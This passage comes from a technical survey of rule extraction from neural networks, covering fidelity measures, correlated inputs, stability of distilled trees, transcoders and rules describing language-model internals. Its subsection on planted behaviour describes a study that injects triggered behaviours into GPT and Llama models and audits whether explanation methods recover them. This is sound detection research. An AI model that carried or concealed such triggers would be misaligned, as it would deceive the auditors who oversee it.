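| Happy faces, pixels | 2,304 | 6,765 | 93.1% | 75% |
| MNIST digits, patches | 5,624 | 1,825 | 99.1% (96.9%) | 10% |
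| Happy faces, patches | 5,666 | 7,277 | 91.5% (75.5%) | 75% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, patches | 9,832 | 22,233 | 76.6% (52.1%) | 10% |

The rows differ in method, the model explained and how long the rules could get, so small differences mean little, but the broad pattern is fairly clear. When a few features determine the output in most cases, about 20 rules or fewer lose only a few percentage points of fidelity. The loss is larger when the output depends on many features that each contribute a little or apply to few cases, and high fidelity then requires hundreds or thousands of rules.

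The number of inputs is a poor predictor of which of these will happen. The newsgroup network has over 50 times as many inputs as the personality forest, yet the rules for space correct about 75% of the cases that a constant answer gets wrong and the rules for electronics about 57%, compared with at most 35% for the personality rules. CGXplain needed only about six rules to match networks with at least 1,000 genetic and clinical inputs on 90% to 95% of patients, though rules learned without using the networks matched them almost as often.

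A majority vote shows why many weak features are a problem. The three rules for pairs among inputs 1 to 3 match a vote among five inputs on 81.25% of input combinations. The same rules match a vote among 21 inputs on 63.4% of combinations and a vote among 101 inputs on 56.0%, which is only slightly better than always giving the same answer. Each input matters less as the number of inputs grows, so any short list of ordinary rules leaves out more of what decides the vote. A short list could still match a network that relied on only three of its 101 inputs.

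### Which tasks researchers have tested

Most of the evidence for small losses of fidelity comes from small datasets and small networks. Bologna and colleagues tested their method on four datasets of 150 to 683 cases. The divorce data has 170 cases, so each test group in ten-way cross-validation has only 17 people. TREPAN's networks had at most 40 hidden units, and the ones that NN2Rules described exactly had nine. Researchers also choose their own test problems, and a method that fails on a dataset is less likely to be published.

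The larger tests don't measure how much fidelity would be lost with only 16 rules, because they let the number of rules grow. They show that thousands of rules can match an image network fairly well. Bologna and colleagues cite earlier work as evidence that the simplest approach, fitting a decision tree to a deep network's answers, generally gives unsatisfactory fidelity.

Short rules also tend to match a network best on tasks where the network has little advantage over them. On the breast cancer data, Bologna and colleagues' networks were right in 97.0% of cases and the extracted rules in 96.9%. On the ionosphere data, the rules were slightly more accurate than the networks. A lender or hospital with a task like these could follow Rudin's advice and use the rules directly. But on MNIST, the network misclassified about 0.5% of digits. Even the 6,064 pixel rules, far too many to read, misclassified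 3.9%, about seven times as many.

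## Whether agreement on test cases shows how the network works

A rule set that matches a network on nearly every test case may still name the wrong inputs. Suppose a network outputs yes exactly when input A is on and ignores every other input, while a rule set outputs yes exactly when input B is on. If A and B have the same value in 980 of 1,000 test cases, the rule set matches the network in those 980, so its fidelity is 98%. The rule set is wrong in the other 20, which are the only cases that could show which input the network uses.

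A small test may contain no case in which A and B differ. The divorce data left only 17 people in each test group. If A and B differ in 2% of people, a random group of 17 has about a 71% chance of including none of them, and the rule then scores 100%. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) describes the extreme case, in which two inputs are perfectly correlated. A rule about the wrong one has perfect fidelity however many cases the test contains. If the same network later meets people for whom A and B are unrelated, and each is on half the time, the rule's fidelity falls to 50%. So a rule set can match the network on every test case and still omit a feature that the network relies on.

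The most direct check is to change one input at a time and run the network again. Switching B always changes the rule set's output but never changes this network's. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) argues that single changes are enough to find out which attributes a model uses, because if changing each of several attributes alone has no effect, changing them together has none either. This is true only if each single change leaves the output the same for every possible input. Suppose a network outputs yes when at least one of two alarms is on, and both are on in every test case. Switching off either alarm alone doesn't change the output, but switching off both does.

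### When one answer is much more common

A rule set that always gives the same answer has high fidelity when the network gives that answer much more often than any other, as with the majority vote whose inputs are mostly on. If a network outputs "no" in 950 of 1,000 cases, the rule set "always no" has a fidelity of 95%.

One correction is to report fidelity separately for the network's yes and no cases. Another is Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance:

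kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the rule set and the network would agree if the rule set gave the same number of yes answers but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table compares "always no" with two other rule sets for the same network.

| Rule set | Fidelity | On the 50 yes cases | On the 950 no cases | Kappa |
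|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always no | 95% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Finds 30 yes cases, with 20 false alarms | 96% | 60% | 97.9% | 0.58 |
| Finds all 50 yes cases, with 60 false alarms | 94% | 100% | 93.7% | 0.60 |

The last rule set has the lowest fidelity, but it is the only one that would show an auditor every case in which the network outputs yes. Someone who chose by fidelity alone would rank it below a rule that always gives the same answer.

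These corrections don't solve the problem of correlated inputs. If A is on in half of the 1,000 cases and the 20 errors split evenly between the two classes, the rule about B is 98% accurate on each class and has a kappa of 0.96. Only cases in which A and B differ can show that the rule is wrong.

### Several rule sets with the same fidelity

In the five-input unit that needs three inputs on, the rule "if input 1 is on, yes" has a fidelity of 68.75%. The unit treats its inputs alike, so the same rule about any other input has the same fidelity. Yet any two of these five rules give opposite answers on half of the 32 input patterns. Fidelity gives no reason to prefer one, so a program that prints only one of them has picked it arbitrarily. Longer rule sets have the same problem. The set of three pair rules has ten versions, one for each trio of inputs, and all ten have a fidelity of 81.25%.

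Exact ties are rare in real data, but near ties cause similar trouble because a program compares rule sets on a limited sample. Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, work out how large the sample must be. Suppose one rule set beats another by an average of d per case, and the difference between their errors has variance σ² from case to case. A fresh sample of n cases will favour the same rule set with 95% probability if

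n > 2 × 1.645² × σ² / d²

The formula includes a factor of 2 because chance affects both the old sample and the new one. If two rule sets have fidelities of 90% and 89.5% and disagree with each other on 5% of cases, σ² is about 0.05 and the formula requires about 10,800 cases. If the gap is 0.05 percentage points instead, it requires more than a million.

They tested this on random forests, which they trained once and left unchanged. The first forest classified breast lumps seen in mammograms as malignant or benign. They invented 1,000 cases, labelled them with the forest, fitted a tree of depth three, and repeated this 100 times with new cases. Two trees had the same structure if they used the same feature at each branching point. The most common structure appeared in 44 of the 100 trees. On a second breast cancer dataset, with 30 features, the most common structure appeared in only 11.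 They then let the program keep adding cases, up to 100,000, until the choice of structure was stable. With this change, the most common structure appeared in all 100 trees for the first dataset and 94 for the second.

Rule lists varied as well. With small samples of the mammogram data, the most common list appeared 21 times in 100 and another appeared 19 times. With larger samples, the first appeared only once and the second 94 times. Both lists contained the same three rules in a different order, which matters because the first rule that applies determines the patient's estimated risk. Someone who extracted a list from 1,000 cases would probably have got one that larger samples rarely produce.

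Some of this variation is harmless to a reader who only wants predictions. The trees for the second dataset often differed in whether they used the radius, perimeter or area of cell nuclei, which naturally rise together. A doctor may not care which of these the tree uses, but an engineer who wants to predict the effect of a fault in the program that measures perimeters needs to know which one the model uses.

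An earlier experiment shows that fidelity may not reveal the problem. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, fitted five-layer trees to a forest trained on simulated data with five features. The trees agreed with the forest on about 95% of new cases on average, and raising the limit from 10,000 invented cases per branching point to a million did not significantly change this agreement. But all 100 trees fitted to one forest had the same structure only with the higher limit. Zhou and colleagues don't think this variation matters much if the tree replaces the forest, because the tree then determines each prediction. If the tree is supposed to show how the forest makes predictions, they require a structure that others can reproduce.

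Researchers don't always check whether the trees they fit to a model's answers are stable. *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-box Machine Learning Models* (2022) notes that several earlier studies it discusses had not considered this. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) checked by extracting ten trees for a task about diabetes risk and comparing them.

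The two studies of stability by Hooker and his colleagues used random forests, not neural networks, and measured only the variation that comes from inventing new cases. Retraining the model could change the tree too. A tree may also be stable but wrong, because more cases of the same kind can't separate the effects of inputs that always change together. Inventing cases in which those inputs change independently can help. In the 2022 experiments, each on/off feature had a 10% chance of flipping. If A and B each flip independently with that probability, the share of cases in which they agree falls from 98% to about 81%. A rule about A still matches the network perfectly, so a program could easily choose it over a rule about B.

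### Simplified transformers on new kinds of input

If a simplified model relies on patterns that hold only in familiar data, it should match the original less well on unfamiliar data. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled test of this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. They first trained transformers on sequences of brackets in which each closing bracket must match the most recent unclosed bracket. The 200,000 training sequences used 20 types of bracket and were nested at most ten deep.

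A transformer uses attention to select information from earlier symbols. It computes a list of numbers, called a query, for the current position and compares it with a similar list, called a key, for each earlier position. It then takes most of its information from the positions whose keys match best. Friedman and colleagues simplified the queries and keys in the second of the network's two layers in two ways. Dimensionality reduction kept only the few directions in which the lists varied most, and clustering replaced each list with the nearest of a small number of typical ones. They computed these directions and typical lists from 1,000 training sequences, put the simplified lists back into the network, and compared its predictions with the original's.

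On familiar bracket structures, the simplified network matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions, even with its lists cut from 32 dimensions to four. On new structures, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often made different predictions. On sequences nested more deeply than any in training, the original was correct about 75% of the time. A simplified version with eight dimensions did worse at depths of 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. The simplified lists seemed to preserve whether a bracket's depth was odd or even but lose some finer detail.

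Simplification can also make a network look better than it is. When Friedman and colleagues made the second layer put all its attention on the single best match, the simplified network behaved like the original on every test set except the deeply nested one, where it was slightly more accurate.

They then trained larger transformers, with four layers of four attention heads each, to predict the next character in Java code. They simplified one head at a time and measured how often the simplified network agreed with the original on characters that the original predicted correctly. Agreement was higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which the networks had not seen in training. The gap was largest for closing brackets and for words that had appeared earlier in the same function. On repeated words, simplifying one head that seems to copy earlier text reduced agreement to 75% on Java and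 to as little as 61% on an unseen language. But agreement was not clearly lower on Java code with deeper nesting. Friedman and colleagues suggest that in code written by people, other clues in the context help to identify the right bracket.

The result is relevant to rule extraction because rules fitted to familiar cases can also omit a feature that matters only on new ones. But these simplified networks aren't rule sets, although researchers have long used clustering to extract discrete rules from recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. The transformers were also small, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time.

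Later work looked more directly at whether matching outputs means matching internal steps. Much of it concerns transcoders, more readable networks trained to reproduce what part of another network does to its input. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested them on a network whose true internal vectors were available for comparison. The transcoder's output had a normalised squared error of 0.01, where 0 is a perfect match, but the vectors it recovered had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 to the true ones. A similarity of 1 means the same direction, and 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. A rival method had an error of 0.038 and a similarity of 0.465. In this comparison, the method with the smaller error also recovered the internal vectors more accurately, though still imperfectly.

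The steps can also differ in kind. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a toy network of logical operations to show that a transcoder covering several layers can replace a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step calculations that gives the same results. A 2025 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability papers, gives another toy example but adds that the mechanisms can differ only so much, because a transcoder has to match the network after every step. Similarly, two sorting programs with the same memory contents after each step are probably the same program. A rule set fitted only to a network's final answers does not have to match its intermediate steps.

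### Fidelity and what makes the network accurate

People who use rules to learn about a subject also want to know whether the rules contain what makes the network better than simpler models. *Faithful to What?*, which an ICLR listing includes among the conference's 2026 presentations, examines this for networks that predict a number. The surrogate g is linear, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and is fitted to the network f. Fidelity is measured by a "linearity score":

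λ(f) = 1 − average of (f(x) − g(x))² / variance of f(x)

The score is 1 if the surrogate reproduces the network's outputs exactly and 0 if it does no better than always predicting the network's average output. The same formula with the correct answers in place of f(x) gives R², a standard measure of accuracy.

*Faithful to What?* first tests the linearity score on y = x sin x with some noise, a curve that no straight line fits. The network's R² was 0.98, while the surrogate's R² and the linearity score were both about zero, as they should be. On data about medical insurance costs, the linearity score was 0.92, so the surrogate matched the network closely. But it predicted the actual costs less well, with an R² of 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for a linear model fitted directly to the data.

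Part of this result follows from the method. If 0.78 is the best that any linear model can do, a linear surrogate can't capture whatever raises the network to 0.87. The further drop to 0.67 is harder to explain. If both linear models were the best possible fits to their targets on the tested cases, the 0.11 difference between their scores would be the part of the network's 0.13 error that a linear correction could remove. Such a correction would raise the network's R² to about 0.98. That seems an implausibly large gain from so simple a correction, so the surrogate may just have been a poor fit. Even so, a surrogate can match the network closely overall and still miss the small part of its behaviour that gives it an advantage.

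Another experiment used California house prices. The network and surrogate learned from homes in the middle 80% of the income distribution, and the test also included homes from the lowest and highest 10%. The error columns give a typical error in the predicted price.

| Homes tested | Linearity score | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% by income | 0.651 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
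| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | 0.675 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

*Faithful to What?* stresses that the surrogate matched the network about equally well on the middle and highest groups, but was much less accurate than the network on the middle group and more accurate on the highest. Kodavanti and colleagues' rules likewise did better than their network on breast cancer patients with unusual measurements. A user can't tell from fidelity alone whether to trust the network or the surrogate when the population changes.

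Measuring fidelity only on the middle group would have missed the low score for the poorest areas. But some of the drop may come from the formula. It divides by the variance of the network's output, so the same absolute disagreement gives a lower score in a group whose predicted prices vary less.

Even an accurate network with a perfectly faithful explanation may mislead a scientist about the world. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) compares two models that both predict a phenomenon perfectly, though only one shares the phenomenon's internal structure. Tests of accuracy and faithfulness give the same results for both, but a scientist who infers the phenomenon's structure from a faithful explanation would be right with one model and wrong with the other. To tell them apart, the scientist needs other information, such as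 an independent theory or training data in which a known confounding factor is no longer correlated with the outcome.

### Testing on altered inputs

Defenders of fidelity can reply that the measure is sound but needs better test cases. If familiar cases can't distinguish A from B, researchers can measure fidelity on cases chosen to distinguish them.

Lakkaraju and colleagues did this with five-layer networks on three tasks: predicting whether defendants released on bail would commit new crimes, whether students would graduate on time, and whether patients had diabetes. Each dataset covered two states, school districts or counties. They fitted the rules on data from one place and measured fidelity on both. An older method, MUSE, fits rules to the network's answers on the training data. Their method, ROPE, makes several small changes to each case and counts a rule as wrong on that case if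 any of the changes makes the network's answer differ from the rule's. They also divided the cases into clusters and fitted a separate ROPE rule set to each. The table shows fidelity in the original place, then in the new one.

| Task | MUSE | ROPE, one rule set | ROPE, one per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | 75% → 59% | 64% → 61% | 82% → 77% |
| Graduation | 66% → 51% | 65% → 63% | 73% → 71% |
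| Diabetes | 79% → 61% | 73% → 69% | 84% → 78% |

In the new place, agreement with the network fell by 15 to 18 percentage points for the MUSE rules and by two to six for the ROPE rules. But a single ROPE rule set started with lower agreement than MUSE, and on the bail data it ended only two points higher. The ROPE version with clusters had the highest agreement in both places, though a reader has to find the nearest cluster before applying its rules.

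Lakkaraju and colleagues also tested explanations of a model that was itself a rule set, so the correct rules were known. They built the explanations from the other place's data. On the bail task, the MUSE explanation shared an average of 4.4 rules with the true set, and the single ROPE rule set shared 6.2. Making explanations withstand changes to the inputs therefore seems to bring their rules closer to the model's, at least when the model is a rule set.

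A related guarantee holds for models that output numbers. If the largest disagreement between the explanation and the model under any permitted change, averaged over cases, is at most ε, then changing one feature by a permitted amount moves both outputs by the same amount, to within 2ε on average. A rule based on B would fail this test if the network used only A. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a similar idea, training transcoders to match both the original's output and the rate at which that output changes with its inputs.

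These tests can establish which inputs affect the network's output within the range of changes tried. They can't guarantee fidelity under other changes, and Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that people often don't know in advance which changes will matter. In Friedman and colleagues' experiment, the network that attended only to the best match passed the test on new bracket structures but failed the one on deeper nesting. A failure matters less if the altered cases are impossible, such as the pensioners under 30, so it makes sense to report fidelity on those cases separately.

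Even a test on every possible input does not show which steps the network uses internally. One network might decide whether exactly one of two switches is on by computing "(x and not y) or (y and not x)", and another by computing "(x or y) and not (x and y)". They agree on all four inputs, so any rule set has the same fidelity to both. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls matching the outputs behavioural faithfulness and matching the internal steps explanatory faithfulness. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a behavioural test can distinguish only between mechanisms that behave differently. In a LessWrong discussion of cross-layer transcoders, one participant suggested that faithfulness is really about matching on new kinds of input. The reply was that two models could both multiply any numbers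 perfectly and still use different methods.

A loan applicant has little reason to care about this difference, since both methods would lead to the same decision. But an engineer who wants to repair the network by changing one of its units needs to know the steps the network takes, and has to look inside it to find them.

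## Rules over learned features and rules for language models

Explaining image networks took thousands of rules partly because a rule about individual pixels has to be repeated for every place an object can appear. In an image of 64 by 64 pixels, a wheel 20 pixels across can be in 45 × 45 = 2,025 places, and a rule that begins "if pixel 312 is dark" fits only some of them. A dark pixel may also be a shadow, so each rule would need conditions on many pixels, and wheels of other sizes would need more rules. The single condition "there is a wheel" could replace all of these pixel conditions.

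If raw inputs are the main problem, short rules should match a network much better when their conditions refer to features the network has learned. But "there is a wheel" is a short condition only because part of the network detects the wheel. The theorem about program length still applies to the rules together with that part, which can be most of the network. Short, faithful rules tend to be easier to find when their conditions come from later layers, but those rules explain less of the network. At the extreme, the rule "if the output unit for cars is the largest, the answer is car" is exact but doesn't explain how the network recognizes cars.

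### Filters and prototypes

A convolutional network slides filters, which are small grids of weights, across an image. Each filter's output shows how strongly each part of the image matches the filter's pattern. Filters in later layers work on the outputs of earlier ones, so they can respond to complicated things such as trees or faces, wherever these appear.

*ERIC* (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020) turns each filter in a chosen layer into an on/off symbol. A filter is on for an image if its total output is above its average over the training images. A tree learner then finds rules that predict the network's answer from these symbols. Finally, a person names a filter by looking at the ten training images it responds to most strongly.

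The test network was a 16-layer VGG, trained to distinguish three kinds of road scene at a time out of five: desert roads, driveways, forest roads, highways and streets. For each of the ten possible combinations of scenes, the method produced 25 to 36 rules with about five conditions each. These rules used only 33 to 56 of the 512 filters in the network's last convolutional layer.

Townsend and colleagues show fidelity only in charts, but its possible range can be calculated from the accuracies. For deserts, forests and streets, the network was right on 94.7% of test images and the 25 rules on 90.3%, so they agreed on between 85.0% and 95.6% of images. For driveways, forests and streets, the network scored 90.9% and the rules 69.6%, which puts fidelity between 60.5% and 78.7%. Bologna and colleagues' pixel rules for the same type of network had higher fidelity on other tasks, but there were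 at least 1,104 of them. Using filters greatly reduced the number of rules but did not make them reliably faithful to the network.

Townsend and colleagues also tried to explain more of the network by extracting rules for several layers and chaining them. Accuracy fell as they added layers, and the number of conditions grew exponentially, much as it did in the older unit-based methods. The short rule sets cover only the steps after the last convolutional layer, so they don't explain how the network recognises a tree.

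ProtoPNet is a network designed to be easier to explain. It learns prototypes, which are typical patches of training images, and classifies a new image by how closely its patches resemble them. In *Global Interpretability for ProtoPNet Using Rule-Based Explanations*, Parise and Mac Namee (2025) mark each prototype as present or absent in an image, then use a version of RIPPER, an established rule learner, to derive rules from the results. One rule classifies an image as a black-billed cuckoo when prototypes 77 and 78 are present and prototype 22 is absent.

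On photographs of ten kinds of bird, the method produced 71 rules with an average of 2.42 conditions each. The rules matched the network on 57 of 81 test images (70.4%). With so few test images, the margin of error is about ten points either way. The rule learner also had only 196 images to learn from, fewer than three per rule.

The conversion to symbols may have caused some of the loss. Parise and Mac Namee add random noise to each prototype's score before deciding whether the prototype is present. If they did this exactly as they describe, a prototype with a score of zero would count as present about 63% of the time. Even without the noise, a network that adds up many degrees of resemblance is hard to describe with a few on/off conditions. The majority vote was hard to describe for the same reason, and the difficulty arises whether the network adds up pixels or patches of plumage.

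### Words in the text and words in the network

A fair test of whether raw inputs are to blame would change only what the rules' conditions refer to. *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this with language models trained to classify texts, for example to separate spam from ordinary text messages. It fits two kinds of rule set to each model's answers, one with conditions on the words in the text and the other with conditions on the model's internal state, where each condition is labelled with a word.

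The labels come from the model's own vocabulary. A language model's last step turns its internal numbers into a score for every word in that vocabulary. Gao and colleagues apply this step to the middle and later layers, after correcting for the average effect of the remaining layers. If "worse" is among the highest-scoring words anywhere in the text, the condition "worse" is on. They exclude the names of the classes, which would reveal the answer, and choose the conditions that best separate the texts the model puts in different classes. They then fit either a logical formula with at most five conditions or a scorecard, which adds up a weight for each condition that is on.

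The table gives fidelity on held-out texts. On the last three tasks, which have more than two classes, a formula can use five conditions for each class.

| Task | Constant answer | Scorecard, 16 words in the text | Formula, up to 5 internal conditions | Scorecard, 16 internal conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam messages | 50.0% | 92.3% | 98.0% | 98.3% |
| Sentiment | 56.2% | 62.3% | 81.8% | 84.3% |
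| Formality | 51.5% | 78.7% | 94.0% | 95.3% |
| Film reviews | 52.2% | 69.8% | 83.3% | 89.5% |
| Toxicity | 57.2% | 61.0% | 89.5% | 90.5% |
| Sarcasm | 54.8% | 66.3% | 69.3% | 75.0% |
| Hate speech | 47.7% | 65.3% | 67.3% | 66.0% |
| Voice commands, 3 classes | 33.3% | 98.0% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Voice commands, 7 classes | 14.0% | 81.7% | 86.5% | 86.3% |

On the six two-class tasks, scorecards with internal conditions had an average fidelity of 88.8%, compared with 71.7% for scorecards with words. A single internal condition reached 76.7%. This is strong evidence that much of the lost fidelity came from the raw inputs. They don't explain all of it, because fidelity on sarcasm stayed at 75% and internal conditions hardly helped with hate speech.

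The rules also didn't just copy an answer the model had already reached. At layer 14, the position where the model will give its verdict predicted the final answer for only 55% to 60% of texts. On three of the tasks, 16 conditions from the rest of the text at the same layer predicted it for 83% to 89%. But the earlier layers had already done most of the text processing, and the rules don't describe how.

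Here too, overall fidelity was high, but the scorecards gave the model's answer only 66.2% of the time on the 281 texts that the models got wrong in the two-class tasks. When Gao and colleagues refitted the weights to the correct answers instead of the models' answers, average fidelity hardly changed, at 88.7%. So the agreement seems to come mostly from conditions that are useful for the task, and much less from the model's particular way of weighing them.

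### When the name is wrong

When a rule uses symbols from inside a network, someone has to say what the symbols mean, and they can get a meaning wrong even if the rule is exact. One of ERIC's rules classifies a scene as a street when one filter is on and another is off, and Townsend and colleagues read it as "crowd and no grass". The name "crowd" comes from the ten images that activate the filter most strongly. But the filter counts as on whenever its output is above average, which may be true for many images without a crowd. Other filters were hard to name. The top images for one, named "TreesMisc", had little in common except something in the middle, such as a car, a lake or some planks.

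Gao and colleagues measured how often the text contained the word that named a condition when that condition was on. The average was only 9.8%. In a message complaining that a film was "soooo bad", for example, "soooo" turned on the condition "amazing". Scorecards that counted a condition only when its word appeared in the text had a fidelity of 63.3%, while those that counted it only when the word was absent had 88.6%, almost as high as with both. Some of the signal came from positions with no letters or digits, such as punctuation. Leaving out those positions reduced fidelity on toxicity from 90.5% to 84.7%.

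A better name for the condition might help, but there may be no ordinary word for what it detects. On four tasks, Gao and colleagues compared rules whose conditions were labelled with words against rules whose conditions came from sparse autoencoders. These are small additional networks that rewrite a model's internal numbers as a sum of a few features from a long learned list. The features start without names. Rules that used them had an average fidelity of 91.7%, compared with 89.9% for rules that used the labelled conditions.

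Another of their experiments shows how a symbol can lose its meaning while fidelity rises. They trained a much smaller network to predict the 16 internal conditions from the text, then applied the same scorecards to its predictions. Average fidelity rose from 88.8% to 91.1%, although the small network predicted all 16 conditions correctly for only 18.4% of texts. When they also trained it to match the classifier's answers, fidelity reached 93.3%, but it predicted the conditions less accurately. Most of its mistakes pushed the score towards the classifier's answer, so the predicted condition "bad" had, in effect, partly come to mean "the classifier will answer negative".

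One way to test a rule that describes a set is to give it to someone who hasn't seen the set. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) does this with a language model and sets of words or word fragments. The model is given 30 examples from inside a set and 30 from outside, and writes a rule of at most 20 words, such as "starts with b". In a separate query, it is given only the rule and has to pick out new members of the set. The outside examples match the inside ones in length and frequency, so a rule can't succeed by relying on either. The test still favours broad rules, because it doesn't use the true proportions of items inside and outside the set.

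A good name doesn't guarantee that the network relies on the symbol. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which examines networks that make predictions from tables of data, tests this by keeping only the network components the rule mentions and checking that the rule still matches the network. A rule fails if its agreement depended on some other part of the network. Gao and colleagues tried a weaker test, deleting the words where the most influential condition was on. This moved the classifier's score in the predicted direction an average of 12 percentage points more often than deleting random words did. But deleting a word can change several conditions at once, so the test can't isolate the effect of one.

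### Rules for attention

In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) try to describe the steps inside a language model, not only its final answers. They study the attention heads of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, and use sparse autoencoders to break each head's inputs and outputs into features. Their rules describe which input features activate an output feature.

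The simplest rules are skip-gram rules, which require one feature to occur somewhere before another. For example, one output feature is active at the word "then" if "If" came earlier. An absence rule adds an input that suppresses the output. One feature marks the end of a web address, where "com" follows "://", but "twitter" anywhere before it weakens the feature. Counting rules depend on how often something occurs. For example, another feature tends to become stronger when "games" appears several times.

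Absence rules arise because a head's attention always adds up to 1, so a token that attracts attention leaves less for the others. Suppose "://" matches the head's query with a score of 2, and "twitter" matches with a score of 4. Attention is proportional to e raised to the score, so if no other token gets attention, "twitter" gets 88% of it. If only "://" contributes to the output feature, the feature falls to 12% of its strength without "twitter".

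With 24,576 input features, each output feature has about 600 million possible pairs. Friedman and colleagues use the model's weights to narrow these down to 10,000, then rank the pairs by their weights or by their effect on sample texts. They report that around 100 skip-gram rules describe most of the features well. Features in later layers generally take more rules to describe, and the rules match them less closely.

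Their test was lenient. For each feature, they took the texts that activate it most strongly and an equal number of random texts in which it is inactive, and checked whether the rules could tell them apart. They acknowledge that the random texts rarely resemble those that activate the feature, so a rule that applies too widely lowers the score only slightly. The test also doesn't measure how strongly a feature is active.

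Skip-gram rules alone leave out the features that suppress an output feature. Friedman and colleagues found a suppressing feature for most of the output features they examined, and such features were already common in the first layer. Between 5% and 25% of the texts that fit a skip-gram rule also contained the suppressing feature. People who inspect only the texts that activate a feature would tend to miss the features that suppress it. The conditions in first-layer rules correspond to words, but in later layers they refer to features that themselves need a description.

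### Finding planted behaviour

An auditor may only want to know whether a language model treats some topics differently from others. *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* (Sovrano, 2025) tests whether rules learned from a model's answers can reveal such differences. The methods it compares require numerical data, so the model first rates each topic from 1 to 5 on 11 properties, such as how common, controversial or positive it is. Software then scores the model's explanation of the topic for length, readability and tone.

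Sovrano planted behaviours with known triggers in five models from the GPT and Llama families. When a topic's ratings met a set condition, a program gave the model an extra instruction. For example, if a topic was rated as uncommon and at least moderately positive, the instruction made the model write about it at length. The study used 14 pairs, each consisting of a trigger and the property of the text it affected.

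One of the methods, RuleFit, grows many decision trees, treats their paths as candidate rules, and gives most of these rules a weight of zero. Sovrano's method, RuleSHAP, first uses SHAP to estimate how important each property is overall. It then favours the important properties when it grows the trees and when it chooses among the rules.

RuleSHAP's top-ranked rule was exactly the planted trigger in 57% of cases, compared with 31% for RuleFit and 0% for a single decision tree. Its rate was lowest, at 40%, on the hardest triggers, some of which applied to topics rated 1, 3 or 5 on a property but not 2 or 4. SHAP alone ranked a relevant property first in about 38% of cases, but it can't state a trigger as a rule. RuleSHAP and RuleFit did almost equally well when Sovrano checked instead whether the top rule picked out the right topics, so RuleSHAP's advantage was mainly in exact wording.

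RuleSHAP's rule sets were long, with between 943 and 2,316 rules per model, so an auditor would have to rely on the ranking of rules by importance. The ranking worked very well for one planted behaviour in GPT-4o, where the correct rule had an importance score of 2,006 and the next rule had 111.

Finding a real bias would be harder. The model never had to work out whether a trigger applied, because the program that added the instructions checked this using 11 ratings. The rules could use the same 11 ratings, so the right properties were always available. An auditor who doesn't think of rating topics for controversy can't find a rule about controversy. Sovrano acknowledges that the method needs someone to choose the properties in advance.

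He also looked for patterns in the same models without planting any. GPT-4o, for example, wrote longer and simpler explanations of common topics. For Llama 3.1 8B, the effects had the same direction on new topics 97% of the time on average, so the patterns seem to be real, though most are unsurprising.

### Turning networks into programs

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed a more ambitious use of extraction in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). A network would learn a task, automated tools would convert what it had learned into ordinary code, and other software would prove that the code meets a specification. People would run the code instead of the network. They wouldn't have to understand the code, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and a simple program can do the checking.

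Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tested a method for converting small recurrent networks into Python programs. The method expresses a network's internal state in whole numbers and uses them to build a table of states and transitions. It then searches for a formula that reproduces the table and writes it as a program. It solved 32 of 62 simple algorithmic tasks. GPT-4, which wrote programs without seeing a network, solved 30, and the extraction method solved 13 that GPT-4 did not. The networks were tiny, and each had learned a task that a short program can perform exactly. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) looks for programs in the attention of transformers.

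A task such as arithmetic may have a short program that the network doesn't use. Nikankin and colleagues found that language models do arithmetic with many rough heuristics, each covering a pattern such as a number that ends in 0 or a result in a certain range. Replacing these heuristics with a correct program for addition would give a better calculator. In Zhou's terms, the replacement would be extraction *using* the network, and the program would not describe how the model adds.

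In *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) try to write down such heuristics and test them inside the model. A language model proposes conditions such as "the first number is divisible by 3", and RuleSHAP uses them to separate the problems a model gets right from those it gets wrong. The researchers then replace the outputs of individual neurons with their average values to see which replacements change the answer. For each neuron whose replacement does, they fit a rule that predicts which problems will be affected.

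Testing every neuron separately would take too long, so the method replaces whole groups of neurons and searches further only within groups that could contain an influential one. In comparisons with exhaustive testing, it found 97% of the most influential neurons with about 2% of the computation. Replacing all the neurons it found made at least 97.6% of the correct arithmetic answers wrong.

Across all their experiments, Sovrano and colleagues found 1,749 influential neurons, but only 399 had a rule that scored at least 0.70 on new cases. The score is a correlation, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means chance. So they knew that more than three quarters of the neurons mattered but had no good rule for when. A proof of the kind Tegmark and Omohundro want would need an exact account of every part that can affect the result.

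### Whether a large model has a short account

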